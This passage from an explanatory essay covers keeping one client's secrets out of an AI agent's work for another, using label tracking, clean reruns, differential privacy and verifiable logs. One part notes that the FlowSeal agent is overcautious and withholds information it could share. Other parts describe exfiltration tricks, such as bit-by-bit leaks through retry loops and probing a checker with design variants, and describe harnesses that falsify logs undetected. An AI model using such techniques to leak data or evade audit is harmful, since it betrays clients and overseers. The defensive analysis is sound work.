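They also found two leaks in CaMeL. In one, a program sets a variable called `rich` to true and changes it to false only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable doesn't change, so CaMeL doesn't mark it as secret, and the agent can send an email that depends on it. The other leak is in the loop that retries failed programs, where CaMeL doesn't track labels. An attacker can learn one bit of a secret from whether a policy blocked an attempt, then use the loop to try again until they have the whole secret.

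Like FIDES, LLMbda needs correct labels and a check on every tool that sends something out. The theorem also treats the model as a fixed set of probabilities that depend only on the conversation, so it would not cover the influence of notes the firm had used for fine-tuning. Garby and colleagues acknowledge another limitation: all of the program's data sources have to be inside the program.

LLMbda doesn't model time either, so B might learn something from how long a design takes. It treats a blocked message as an unfinished run, so B might also learn something when no design arrives. One missing design reveals little, but the firm should not let B keep retrying.

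Garby and colleagues also built an agent in LLMbda that first practises on invented data, so error messages from real data never reach the model that writes the code. With GPT-5.2 and all checks on, it completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. One reason is that its code may declare untrusted data trustworthy. A second theorem shows that this can't weaken the protection of secrets. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, but these tests, like those of FIDES, covered just hijacking.

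### Agents that keep their results

Labels also have to last from one task to the next, or the agent's "lessons learned" note about A's tests will lose its label. *SPA* presents a design for agents that store results between requests:

1. The planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. It can use only six kinds of step, such as calling a tool, fetching a stored result or choosing between two branches.
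2. A checker follows the labels through the plan, including both sides of every branch. If a tool call could break the policy, the system rejects the whole plan and doesn't ask for another.
3. Software carries out the approved plan exactly as written.
4. The system stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a short description.

On later requests, the planner is given the descriptions but not the values. To use a stored result, the planner has to include a step that fetches the value, which keeps its original label, so the note about A's tests would still have A's label weeks later.

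The checker looks only at labels, before any tool runs, so B can learn nothing about A's number from a rejected plan. This is not true of the search by Siddiqui and colleagues. A run might still fail later for a reason that depends on the secret.

The planner's input is a possible weak point. The planner writes the descriptions itself, based on what the user typed, and it also receives a record of earlier requests. If an engineer types "save A's 43°C limit for later", that number may be in the record when the planner handles a request for B. Any number the planner writes into a plan gets the label of the current request, so if it copied the 43 into B's plan, the number would be labeled as B's own data.

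In tests with GPT-5.4 nano, the checks cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. In a version that split each task into several requests, so that the agent had to reuse earlier results, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the rejected plans used untrusted data for an important action, so the firm might lose fewer tasks if it enforced only the confidentiality rules. Hiding stored values from the planner made much less difference, since showing them raised completion by only 3.4 percentage points.

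### Who may release a result

The owner of a secret can decide to release a result that depends on it, which is called declassification. At the firm, only A can add B to the list of people who may read A's notes, unless the contract gives the firm that right. Clicking "approve" doesn't give an engineer authority over A's information.

Asking A is awkward, however, because A can't tell whether B's design reveals A's secrets without reading the design, which is confidential to B. The two clients could agree on an outside reviewer, who would have much the same job as the monitor of a clean room. A could also agree in advance to narrow exceptions, such as always letting the agent send other clients their delivery dates.

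Auditors should at least be able to find declassifications afterwards. Garby and colleagues criticise FIDES because it automatically lets short answers, such as yes or no, past a policy. An auditor of a particular run can't tell whether such an answer was harmless or a real leak. In LLMbda, a declassification would be an explicit instruction in the program, which an auditor could search for, but their theorem would no longer guarantee secrecy for a program containing one.

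### When a model makes the decision

A person can't review every message, so Shim and colleagues use a model to review them in their system, FlowSeal. Software intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. It allows messages to recipients the owner trusts and blocks messages to blacklisted recipients. For everyone else, a separate model compares the message with the protected records the agent has read and outputs SAFE or BLOCKED. If a message is blocked, the agent can ask the owner for permission.

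Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless this checker wrongly answers SAFE. The proof therefore depends on how good the checker is. They tested it with an attack in which someone asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and then replaced or removed parts of the system:

| Version of FlowSeal | Confidential items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
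|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |

With elaborate instructions in its prompt but without FlowSeal, the agent leaked 52.2%. The 1.3% leak rate is odd, because a system that blocks everything shouldn't leak anything. The model that graded the runs may have made mistakes, or some data may have got out by a route the software didn't check.

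FlowSeal also cut leakage from 75.6% to 2.3% in an attack that reads the secret from what the agent leaves undeleted. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage was 34.7% under a rival defence and zero under FlowSeal. But that test counted only facts the agent repeated word for word, and Shim and colleagues say paraphrase is the checker's main weakness.

The system is also rather cautious. In a test where the owner had instructions to agree to any request, the agent delivered only 32.7% of the information it could have shared, compared with at least 61% under the other defences. It often didn't ask the owner for permission.

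A more basic objection is that labels were meant to make it unnecessary to judge from a text whether it came from a secret, and FlowSeal's checker makes that judgement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted and rely on the labels and the software that enforces them. If a model can override a label, everyone also has to trust that model.

Shim and colleagues answer that the checker's task is much easier than the agent's. It compares two texts and outputs one word. It isn't given the conversation, so someone who has manipulated the agent hasn't had a chance to persuade the checker. Software calls it whether or not the agent notices a risk, and the labels determine which records it has to compare. Leakage stayed below 2% when they ran the agent on two other models, which supports their argument.

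This is a good defense against people who manipulate agents, but it doesn't solve the firm's problem. The theorem is about whether the design derives from A's notes, while the checker is told to look for anything in the design that someone *could* derive from them. Like other output checks, it should therefore block a 43 that came from the datasheet, and it would probably pass a 44 that would have been 46 without the notes.

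B could even use the checker to find A's number by asking for eleven versions of the design, one for each whole number of degrees from 40 to 50. If only the version with 43 failed to arrive, B would know that 43 was the number in A's notes.

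## Comparing the agent with one that never saw the secret

A checker that reads only B's design and A's notes can't tell where the 43°C came from. The engineering firm can get better evidence from a clean run, which repeats the task with A's notes removed from the agent's context. NEC tried something similar with a single programmer, but an agent can repeat the task hundreds of times.

### Counting the clean runs that give 43°C

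The firm might run the test like this:

1. It restores the agent's context to the moment before A's notes arrived. B's files, the datasheet, the instructions, the tools and the exact model version stay the same.
2. It leaves out the notes and everything the agent wrote after reading them, including saved memories.
3. It repeats the task 300 times in separate sessions, with no reuse of stored answers, and records the threshold in each design.
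4. It does another 300 runs with the notes put back.

Deleting only the notes from a finished conversation isn't enough, because text written from them can still contain traces of them, as a public statement did in Lorup's experiment. The firm also needs the original prompt, because an engineer who reworded the task after seeing a draft may have put some of A's information into the new wording.

Suppose that 43 never appears in the clean runs. If the agent's true probability of writing it without the notes is p, the probability of getting no 43 in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

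p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the clean probability is below about 1%. The agent chose a figure that it would hardly ever choose without the secret, which suggests that it derived the figure from the secret. If 60 of the 300 clean designs contain 43 instead, the clean probability is about 20% and the match is much weaker evidence.

To see how much weaker, suppose that an agent relying on the notes would always write 43. Finding 43 in B's design then changes the odds that the agent relied on them as follows:

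- no 43 in 300 clean runs: odds multiplied by at least 1 / 0.01 = 100
- 60 in 300 clean runs: odds multiplied by 1 / 0.20 = 5

The runs with the notes put back replace that assumption with a measurement:

| 43s in 300 clean runs | 43s in 300 runs with the notes | What the firm learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | The notes account for nearly all the 43s |
| 60 | 180 | The notes account for roughly 120 or more of the 180 |
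| 60 | 60 | The test found no effect on the threshold |

In the middle case, the chance that B's design would not have had 43 without the notes is at least about two-thirds. A would point out that this meets the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. The firm would answer that B's design may be one of the other 60. Discussing copyright cases, Chiba-Okabe (2024) warns in *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* against judging a particular output by how often a model produces outputs of that kind.

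The last row doesn't prove that the notes had no effect. With 60 out of 300 on each side, the notes could still have moved the rate by up to about 6 percentage points in either direction. To narrow that margin to 1 point, the firm would need about 12,300 runs of each kind.

### Comparing whole designs

A's notes may have affected something other than the threshold. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces a test that compares whole texts. The test needs only a model's outputs, so it works with commercial models that hide their probabilities.

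They collect equal numbers of outputs with and without a change to the prompt and turn each into an embedding vector. They measure how similar the original outputs are to one another and how similar they are to the outputs from the changed prompt. Then they shuffle all the outputs into two random groups, many times over, and count how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large as the real one:

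p-value = (1 + shuffles with a difference at least as large) / (1 + all shuffles)

If 9 of 999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%. A small p-value is evidence that the change affected the outputs. Rauba and colleagues point out that a large one means only that the test found no difference in the outputs' meaning.

Changing 43 to 46 barely moves an embedding, so the firm should also count specific choices, such as which sensor the agent picked and whether it included fast charging. It should list these choices before looking at the results, because if it checks 100 unaffected features at the 5% level, about five will appear to differ by chance. Someone who has read A's notes can help with the list, as long as the results don't reach anyone working on B's design.

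### An unnecessary secret may still have been used

If the clean runs often give 43, the agent didn't need A's notes, but it may still have used them when it had them. It might take the threshold from the first suitable document it opens, which is A's notes when they are present and the datasheet in the clean runs. Both sets of runs would then give 43 every time.

Equal rates can also hide effects that cancel out. The agent might copy 43 from the notes in some runs and avoid it in others because it is confidential.

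In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright and generative AI, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that having another source is no defence to copying. Their example builds on a remark by Judge Learned Hand, who imagined a man composing Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" by magic, without ever having known it. The man, whom Lee and colleagues call Shmeats, would own the copyright in his version, though anyone could still copy Keats's. Someone who copies Shmeats's ode can't excuse it by saying they would otherwise have copied Keats's.

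This fits the 43°C case rather well. Anyone may copy Keats's poem, just as anyone may use the datasheet, but that doesn't help the person who copied Shmeats. The datasheet is more useful to the firm as evidence that 43°C was never a secret.

### Releasing the clean run

The firm can discard the first design and give B the output of a clean run instead, much as Siddiqui and colleagues' system does in its last step. The firm then doesn't have to prove what influenced the first design, because B never receives it.

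Lee and colleagues discuss the equivalent case in copyright, where the plaintiff's work was never in the training data. They think the defendant's argument then seems conclusive, and compare it to *Selle v. Gibb*, in which the Bee Gees presented a work tape of themselves composing "How Deep Is Your Love". But it is difficult to prove that the data also contained nothing derived from the plaintiff's work. The firm would likewise have to show that the clean agent had no summary of A's notes.

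Running the agent again usually takes little computation, but it can create bigger problems. B may have spent weeks commenting on the first design, and the firm can't reuse those comments without checking whether they repeat something from A. If the agent has already ordered parts or sent emails, a new run won't undo that. The clean design may also be worse. This isn't unfair to B, who had no right to A's results, but it could put the firm in an awkward position. If the clean agent chooses 47°C and A's notes show that similar batteries catch fire at that temperature, the firm can't responsibly stay silent. Even advising B to test the threshold again would pass on something the firm learned from A. The firm would probably need A's permission to explain the danger.

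Choosing between clean runs can bring the secret back. Suppose that each clean run has a 20% chance of giving 43, and an engineer who has read A's notes looks through 20 of them for the "best" design. The chance that at least one contains 43 is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 98.8%

No clean agent saw the notes, but B now gets 43 almost every time instead of one time in five. Rejecting a design and asking for another has the same effect, as it does in a human clean room.

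The firm can release the first clean run that passes tests written from B's requirements, or let B's engineers choose one. Before comparing any clean run with the exposed design, the firm should also commit to releasing a clean run. If it releases a clean run only when the two differ, B can learn something about the secret from which version it receives.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned the comparison with a clean model into a mathematical guarantee. They were concerned with copyrighted works in training data. For each work C, they imagine a safe model trained without it. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every output y,

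p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

The same limit applies to any group of outputs, including all those that resemble C. If the safe model would reproduce a page of a novel with probability 10⁻³⁰, a model with k = 10 would do so with probability at most about 10⁻²⁷.

The guarantee is much weaker for short secrets. If the clean agent writes 43 with a probability of 20%, k = 1 allows the agent that saw the secret to write it with a probability of up to 40%, and k = 3 allows any probability. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that leaking a few bits can be a serious breach of privacy but is unlikely to infringe a copyright. A's threshold contains only about 3.5 bits, so it is closer to private data than to a copyrighted novel.

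Training a separate model without each work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data into two halves, with each work in only one of them, and train a model on each half. For every output, they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

Suppose that two models have each memorised a different work, and that each recites its own work half the time and never recites the other model's. For each work, the smaller of the two models' probabilities is zero, so the combined model never recites either work.

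A second method starts with a model trained on everything. It samples an output from this full model and rejects the output if its probability is more than 2ᵏ times what it is under at least one of the clean models. If the firm's agent has a 60% probability of writing 43 with the notes and a 20% probability without them, the ratio is 3, or about 1.6 bits. The method would reject 43 at k = 1 and accept it at k = 2.

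### How a near access-free model can still copy

Cohen proved that a near access-free model can reproduce its training data word for word. One proof uses a training method that files each work under a description of its ideas and returns the work when a prompt matches that description. Suppose that a poem is only in the first half of the data, and a user asks for its ideas without quoting it:

- The first model returns the poem with a probability of 100% and anything else with a probability of 0%.
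- The second model has never seen the poem but could produce it by chance, with a probability of, say, 10⁻³⁰.
- The smaller probability is 10⁻³⁰ for the poem and 0 for everything else.
- After rescaling, the combined model returns the poem every time.

This doesn't contradict the theorem by Vyas and colleagues, because their method gives a different k for each prompt. Here k is about 100 bits, which is too large for the guarantee to limit anything.

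Cohen's other proof covers models with a small, fixed k. Each answer can leak up to k bits, and a user can ask repeatedly. In Cohen's construction, each prompt corresponds to one binary digit of the training data, and the model is slightly more likely to give the correct digit than the wrong one. With k = 0.1, it gives the correct digit 53.6% of the time. A user who repeats each prompt often enough and takes the majority answer can reconstruct the entire dataset.

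Nobody would deliberately train such models, but ordinary ones have similar weaknesses. Cohen describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image models protected by a modified version of the rejection method. Repeatedly prompting with a picture's original caption raised the chance of getting at least one copy from 0.40% to 13.64%. In *The Access–Similarity Lens*, Saha, Huang and colleagues found that the rejection method gave only marginal protection against attempts to detect or reconstruct training data, even when it discarded more outputs.

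Near access-freeness is most useful for predicting how often a model will copy. Chiba-Okabe shows that it also limits how strongly a resemblance can count as evidence of access. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model saw a work, and seeing it can raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.105, even a close match should raise their estimate only to about 11%. This limit wouldn't help the engineering firm, because its logs already show that the agent read A's notes.

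### Cohen's clean-room definition

Cohen's alternative applies to the final work a person produces with a model, after any number of prompts. For a copyrighted work c, the clean room is a hypothetical scenario in which the training data contains neither c nor anything derived from it. The person and what they know stay the same.

The definition has two parts:

- A user is β-blameless if, in the clean room for each work c, the probability of producing something substantially similar to c, or to any other copyrighted work outside the training data, is at most β.
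- A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any copyrighted work in the real world.

A careful user whose model unexpectedly recites a poem is blameless, but someone who pastes a poem into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it is not, because they would copy it in the clean room too. The definition covers repeated prompts and prompts based on a work's ideas, so it excludes both failures that Cohen found in near access-free models.

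A training method can meet this definition through differential privacy, which limits how much any one item in the data can affect the result. For datasets D and D′ that differ by one item, and any set S of possible results,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one item could raise the probability of an outcome from 20% to at most about 22%. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148, so the limit would be useless for that outcome.

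Cohen's theorem also requires that no copyrighted work contribute to more than one item in the data. If N is the number of copyrighted works represented there, the training method is (κ, β)-clean whenever

κ ≥ (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ

The proof bounds the probability of copying each work separately. Removing one work removes at most one item from the data, so the real probability of copying that work is at most e^ε times the clean-room probability, plus δ. The clean-room probability is at most β, so summing over N works gives e^ε Nβ + Nδ. The remaining β in the bound covers works that aren't in the data.

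Cohen illustrates the bound with ε = 5, N = 200,000 and, in effect, δ = 0. Stephen King, writing his next bestseller, accepts a risk κ of one in a billion, while someone writing a wedding toast accepts one in ten. The paper gives the required values of β as about 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶, but the formula gives smaller ones:

- e⁵ × 200,000 + 1 ≈ 29.7 million
- bestseller: β ≈ 10⁻⁹ / 29.7 million ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁷
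- wedding toast: β ≈ 10⁻¹ / 29.7 million ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹

The difference matters because Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. With 10⁻⁶, the bound on the toast writer's risk is about 30, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A β of 10⁻⁹ is small enough for the toast, but neither value is nearly small enough for the bestseller.

The δ term can be just as much of a problem. Saha and colleagues trained with δ = 10⁻⁵, so with 200,000 works Nδ alone would be 2. Cohen considers the dependence on N unreasonably pessimistic, since most works are unrelated to what a particular user is writing, and expects that further assumptions could improve it.

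Preparing the data is also hard. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) explains that copying from a derivative work can infringe the copyright in the original, so removing exact duplicates isn't enough. Cohen thinks preparing enough data this way to train a large model from scratch is hopeless, but that preparing the tens of thousands of items fine-tuning might need is feasible, though expensive.

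Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen therefore suggests a simpler rule, under which the model's provider would pay for the infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Saha and colleagues object that outsiders can't test whether a model meets Cohen's definition or is near access-free. They prefer criteria that a plaintiff can try to refute by attacking the model. In their experiments, differentially private training protected much better than the rejection method but lowered quality somewhat. With ε = 5, one image-quality score fell from 0.812 to 0.729.

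If the engineering firm fine-tunes a model on past projects, it could use differential privacy to limit A's influence, but it would have to treat all of A's files as a single item. If it protected ten files with ε = 1 each, the guarantee for all ten together would be only ε = 10, which allows them to make an output up to about 22,000 times more likely. Cohen's definition protects only the expression in a work and lets a user take its ideas, so the firm would have to rely on the privacy guarantee itself to protect A's method.

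### Differential privacy for the context

Differentially private training doesn't protect notes that the agent reads while it works. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, apply the idea to the context. Someone first marks the sensitive words in a document. For each new token, the model then calculates one set of probabilities with those words and another without them. Software blends the two:

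blend = λ × (probabilities with the secret) + (1 − λ) × (probabilities without it)

It uses the largest λ that keeps the blend within a fixed distance of the version without the secret, then draws the next token from that blend.

Suppose the agent is about to write the threshold, its only options are 43 and 45, and the probability of 43 is 60% with A's notes and 20% without them. The blend would give 43 a probability of about 33% at the loosest setting Thareja and colleagues tested and about 24% at the strictest.

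Those limits apply to one token, and the permitted influence adds up over a whole text. For outputs of up to 900 tokens, the total ε was between 16 and 66. Even ε = 16 allows the secret to change an output's probability by a factor of almost 9 million. If a clean agent writes a figure 20% of the time, the formal guarantee would therefore not limit how often an agent that saw the secret writes it.

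The method did better in practice than that suggests. Thareja and colleagues had a small open model paraphrase court judgments, then tried to work out which of five candidates was the hidden name, date or case number. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The table also gives each method's perplexity on the original document, where lower is better:

| Method | Perplexity | Success of the strongest attack |
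|---|---|---|
| Full document, no protection | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Sensitive words removed | 1.46 | 29.0% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.46 | 27.3% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.43 | 29.3% |

Two earlier methods had perplexities of at least 3.96. DP-Fusion was clearly better than those, but in this test it was hardly better than removing the sensitive words. Thareja and colleagues saw a larger gap on medical documents with more private details.

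The guarantee covers only words that someone has marked as sensitive. A tool that looks for names and dates would probably miss a remark that the cheaper sensor failed. The firm could mark all of A's notes, but then the version without the secret is a clean run. Releasing that version corresponds to ε = 0, the strongest possible setting, and needs one calculation per token instead of at least two.

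Blending makes more sense when the answer is supposed to draw on the secret. For example, the firm might want general advice on charging that uses tests from 50 clients without revealing any one client's results. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot, 2025) describes a system for this kind of use. It retrieves the most relevant examples from a private database and tracks the privacy loss from those it selects, keeping the total within a set limit. But if only A has tested a particular battery, a strong privacy guarantee would have to hide most of what A found.

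Generating private text can also require much more computation. *InvisibleInk* (2025), which proposes a more efficient method, reports that the best earlier technique needed at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary generation. *DP-MIND* (2026) addresses contexts of a million tokens, where existing methods have trouble with scale, quality and efficiency. An agent that has read a client's entire project folder could easily have a context that long.

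## Records that show what an agent had access to

A clean run helps the firm only if A believes it was clean. A has reason to doubt that, since the firm picked the files, ran the agent and kept the log. The firm needs records that A's expert can check without trusting the firm, and it has to start keeping them before anyone complains. According to *The Invisible Insider*, a client alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, most companies' AI systems don't keep full logs of prompts, outputs and tool calls by default. Baker Donelson recommends keeping them for at least three years in a form that nobody can overwrite.

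### Listing the inputs

For each design, the firm needs a list of everything that entered the model's context, including the instructions, B's files, the datasheet, every tool result and anything loaded from memory. The firm should record a cryptographic hash of each item as well as its file name, because someone can change a file and keep its name. A hash is a short code that software computes from the item's contents. Changing a single character changes the code, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same code. The firm also has to keep the files, since a hash can't be turned back into a file.

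If the hash of A's notes is on the list, the agent had the notes. But a "lessons learned" note based on A's tests has a different hash, and so does a copy of A's notes with one extra space. A's expert therefore has to read the inputs as well as compare the hashes.

The firm should also hash A's notes on the day they arrive. If A sues two years later and produces notes that mention 43°C, the firm can use the hash to check whether it received that version. This works even if the contract required the firm to delete its copy.

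### Why an unaltered log can still be wrong

To make a log hard to alter, software can include the hash of each entry in the next one:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If the firm edits entry 3, h₃ and every later hash change. A digital signature shows whose key signed each entry, but the firm holds the key and could rewrite and re-sign the whole log. To make this detectable, the firm can regularly send the latest hash to a public timestamping service. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, but if the firm later rewrites the log, it will no longer match the timestamped hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the log never leaves the operator's systems.

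A log can pass all these checks and still be false. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the harness, the software that runs an agent and usually also writes its log. They made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 and adding an invented sentence in the other 14. The log's hash chain passed verification every time. Logs also lose entries by accident. The coding agent SWE-agent left some of the model's tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 ordinary runs.

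*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that an auditor can't rule out omissions from a log by examining the log more closely. Suppose the log would be the same whether the agent opened only B's files or also opened A's notes and the harness didn't record it. An auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so they can't conclude that the agent never opened the notes.

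A therefore has less to prove than the firm. One genuine entry showing that the agent opened the notes would disprove the firm's claim, even if many other entries were missing. To support the claim, the firm has to show that its records would include every access. Without such records, nobody could establish how much Hytera's engineers had read on the server.

If the log entries are numbered, deleting one leaves a gap. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, numbers the entries separately for each channel, such as tool calls or memory. The numbering can't show what happened in a channel that nobody is monitoring. The firm should also number its runs and log each one as it starts. Otherwise, it could repeat the task twenty times and show A only the run it liked best.

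### Records from outside the agent

Dai and colleagues had a separate program keep its own record of everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. The record of exchanges with the model is especially useful to the firm, because a complete copy of what the harness sent is a copy of the context.

They then compared the ledger with the harness's log in both directions. On runs with GPT-5.5, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. AI models also read logs from an earlier set of runs without the ledger. The one that spotted the most alterations found 85% of them but also flagged 42% of the unaltered logs as altered. GPT-5.5's provider had its own copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and they matched the ledger exactly. A should find the provider's copies more convincing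 than the firm's ledger because the firm can't edit them.

However, a provider can add instructions, memories or search results after a request leaves the firm. *AEX* (2026) describes a way to sign the requests sent to a model and the answers it returns, but says the signatures don't rule out hidden prompts or retrieved documents. The firm should turn off any provider-side memory or search, or run a model on its own servers.

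The services an agent calls can also keep records. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that each service sign a receipt containing hashes of what the agent sent and received. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and puts it in a public log. If A had kept its notes on its own server, the server could have issued a receipt each time the agent opened them, and the firm couldn't have deleted those receipts. A missing receipt would prove little, since the agent might have read a copy on the firm's disk. Figuera describes seven other projects that sign receipts for agents' actions, but Signet is the only one in which the service being called signs with its own key.

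### Making unlisted inputs impossible

The record also needs the exact model version, the sampling settings and the version of each tool, because a tool called "search" might cover just B's folder or the firm's entire archive.

The strongest protection against a missing entry is to leave the agent no way to get the input. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues gave the agent a network whose only exit was the program that kept the ledger, and no attempt to connect elsewhere succeeded. The firm should also use a machine that holds only B's files, as in an AI clean room.

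A's expert then needs evidence that these restrictions were in force for the whole run. *Airlock* (2026), a system for containing agents, logs each set of file and network rules with its hash when the rules take effect. It also logs its decisions on file requests and every connection that leaves the protected machine. To save space, it combines all reads and writes of an open file into one entry. The combined entry would be enough for A, who mainly needs to know whether the agent opened the notes.

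### A record for the 43°C design

Suppose that the firm discards its first design and runs the agent again without A's notes. It uses an open-weight model on its own server, and a separate program writes the record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Charger for B, run 2; started September 14, 2026, at 10:02 |
| Model | Exact version, with a hash of the weights; training ended in March 2026 |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0; random seed 88214 |
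| Instructions | Full text, hash 7c1e…; author named |
| Files | B's requirements, hash 20fa…; public datasheet, hash b93d… |
| Memory | None |
| Tools | File reader and calculator; nine results, numbered and hashed |
| Permissions | B's folder only; no network access except to the model |
| Output | Design with a 43°C threshold, hash e417… |
| Timestamp | Hash of the whole record, received by an outside service at 10:41 |

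A wrote its notes in June. The record supports some of the firm's claims much better than others:

| The firm's claim | Does the record support it? |
|---|---|
| B received the design from this run | Yes, if the hash of B's copy matches |
| The agent didn't have A's notes or a summary of them | Yes, if the program saw everything sent to the model and A's expert has read it |
| The agent couldn't have opened A's notes | Yes, if the permissions stayed in force throughout |
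| The agent had a public source for 43°C | Yes, if the datasheet gives that figure |
| The model didn't learn 43°C from A's notes in training | Yes, if the hash matches the weights released before June |
| The author of the instructions didn't know what A's notes said | No |
| The first design didn't derive from A's notes | No, because this record covers a different run |

The firm can partly show what the author of the instructions knew. The expert can check the instructions for hints, and the log of A's folder would show whether the author had opened the notes. But no computer log would show that a colleague had mentioned 43°C to the author over lunch. The firm should also keep every draft of the instructions and every rejected design, since an engineer can steer the agent through either.

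If the firm had fine-tuned the model after June, the hash would identify the weights but not the data used to fine-tune them, so the firm would also need a similar list of that data.

### Running the model again

An expert can test the record by giving the listed inputs to the same model and comparing the result with B's design. This checks whether the firm has told the truth about what the agent had access to, whereas a clean run measures what the agent does without the notes. The expert should reuse the recorded tool results, because web pages may have changed since the original run.

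Rerunning a model from an accurate record may not reproduce the same text. One reason is that models usually choose words by random sampling, although using the same random seed repeats the same choices. Rounding is harder to control. If a computer rounds to three digits after each step, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, but to 101 when the two small numbers are added first. The order of additions in a language model can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one word, which may then change the rest of the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with no random sampling answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts.

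Their own method avoids most of this problem by feeding the recorded text through the model instead of writing a new one. At each position, the expert's copy of the model calculates which token it would have picked with the same seed. The test then measures

gap = score of the token the expert's copy picks − score of the token in the record

where both scores include the random numbers set by the seed. The gap is zero when the tokens match, as more than 98% did in honest runs. With false alarms limited to 1%, the test detected a cheaper, compressed version of a model almost perfectly from 300 tokens (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Subtler changes took thousands of tokens. With one of the three models, the test couldn't reliably detect a small change in temperature when the honest runs came from different types of hardware.

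An average over a whole design could easily miss a change to one number. If 98% of the tokens in a 1,000-token design match, rounding alone could account for the other 20, but one of them could be a 46 that someone changed to 44. The expert should therefore compare the model's scores for 46 and 44 at the threshold. If 46 scores much higher, rounding is unlikely to explain the 44.

The firm also shouldn't choose the seed. It could try seeds until the clean agent wrote 43, just as an engineer could pick a 43 from a batch of clean runs, and the resulting record would pass the test. An outsider should pick the seed after the firm has committed to its list of inputs.

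*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a similar check could reveal undeclared text in the prompt. While the model writes, the software stores a compact fingerprint of its 128 largest internal values every 32 tokens. An expert recalculates the values from the declared prompt and rejects the output if more than 38 differ in rough size. Honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28 differences, while runs with undeclared instructions, such as one to praise tacos, had at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues expect small changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect.

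This could expose a firm that had left A's notes off its list. But the firm could get around it by writing the design with the notes, then feeding the finished text through the model with only the clean inputs and saving those fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues point out that fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Their test with a fixed seed is harder to fool this way.

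Exact reproduction is also becoming more practical. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested modes of two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, that are meant to give the same results however busy the server is. Both vLLM setups gave the same results with a Llama model, but every setup of either program had some mismatches with a Gemma model. Qin and colleagues built their own program, which gave identical results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Their program requires the same model and configuration each time, so the firm would have to keep or recreate its setup.

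None of these methods works for customers of a closed model, because they have neither the weights nor the provider's hidden prompts. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a cryptographic alternative in which the provider publishes a commitment to its model and hidden prompts, then proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation are consistent with that commitment, without revealing the model or the prompts. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. By default, the system can accept an answer even if just under half of its tokens break the declared sampling rule, so it can catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model but can't establish where a single 43 came from.

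*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends sample-based proofs to a model with 70 billion parameters. The model's top token matched the standard model's about 85% of the time. The paper doesn't claim that checking a small sample authenticates a whole run.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that even the operating system can't read or change. The hardware can then sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it loaded.

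Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used a signed attestation from an enclave to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter. The attestation contains a hash of the filter program and a hash of the user's request and the answer. Anyone with the program's source code can calculate the expected hashes and check the signature. These checks detected every attempt to tamper with the filter, the attestation or the answer. Running the agent in the enclave made it about 34% slower on average.

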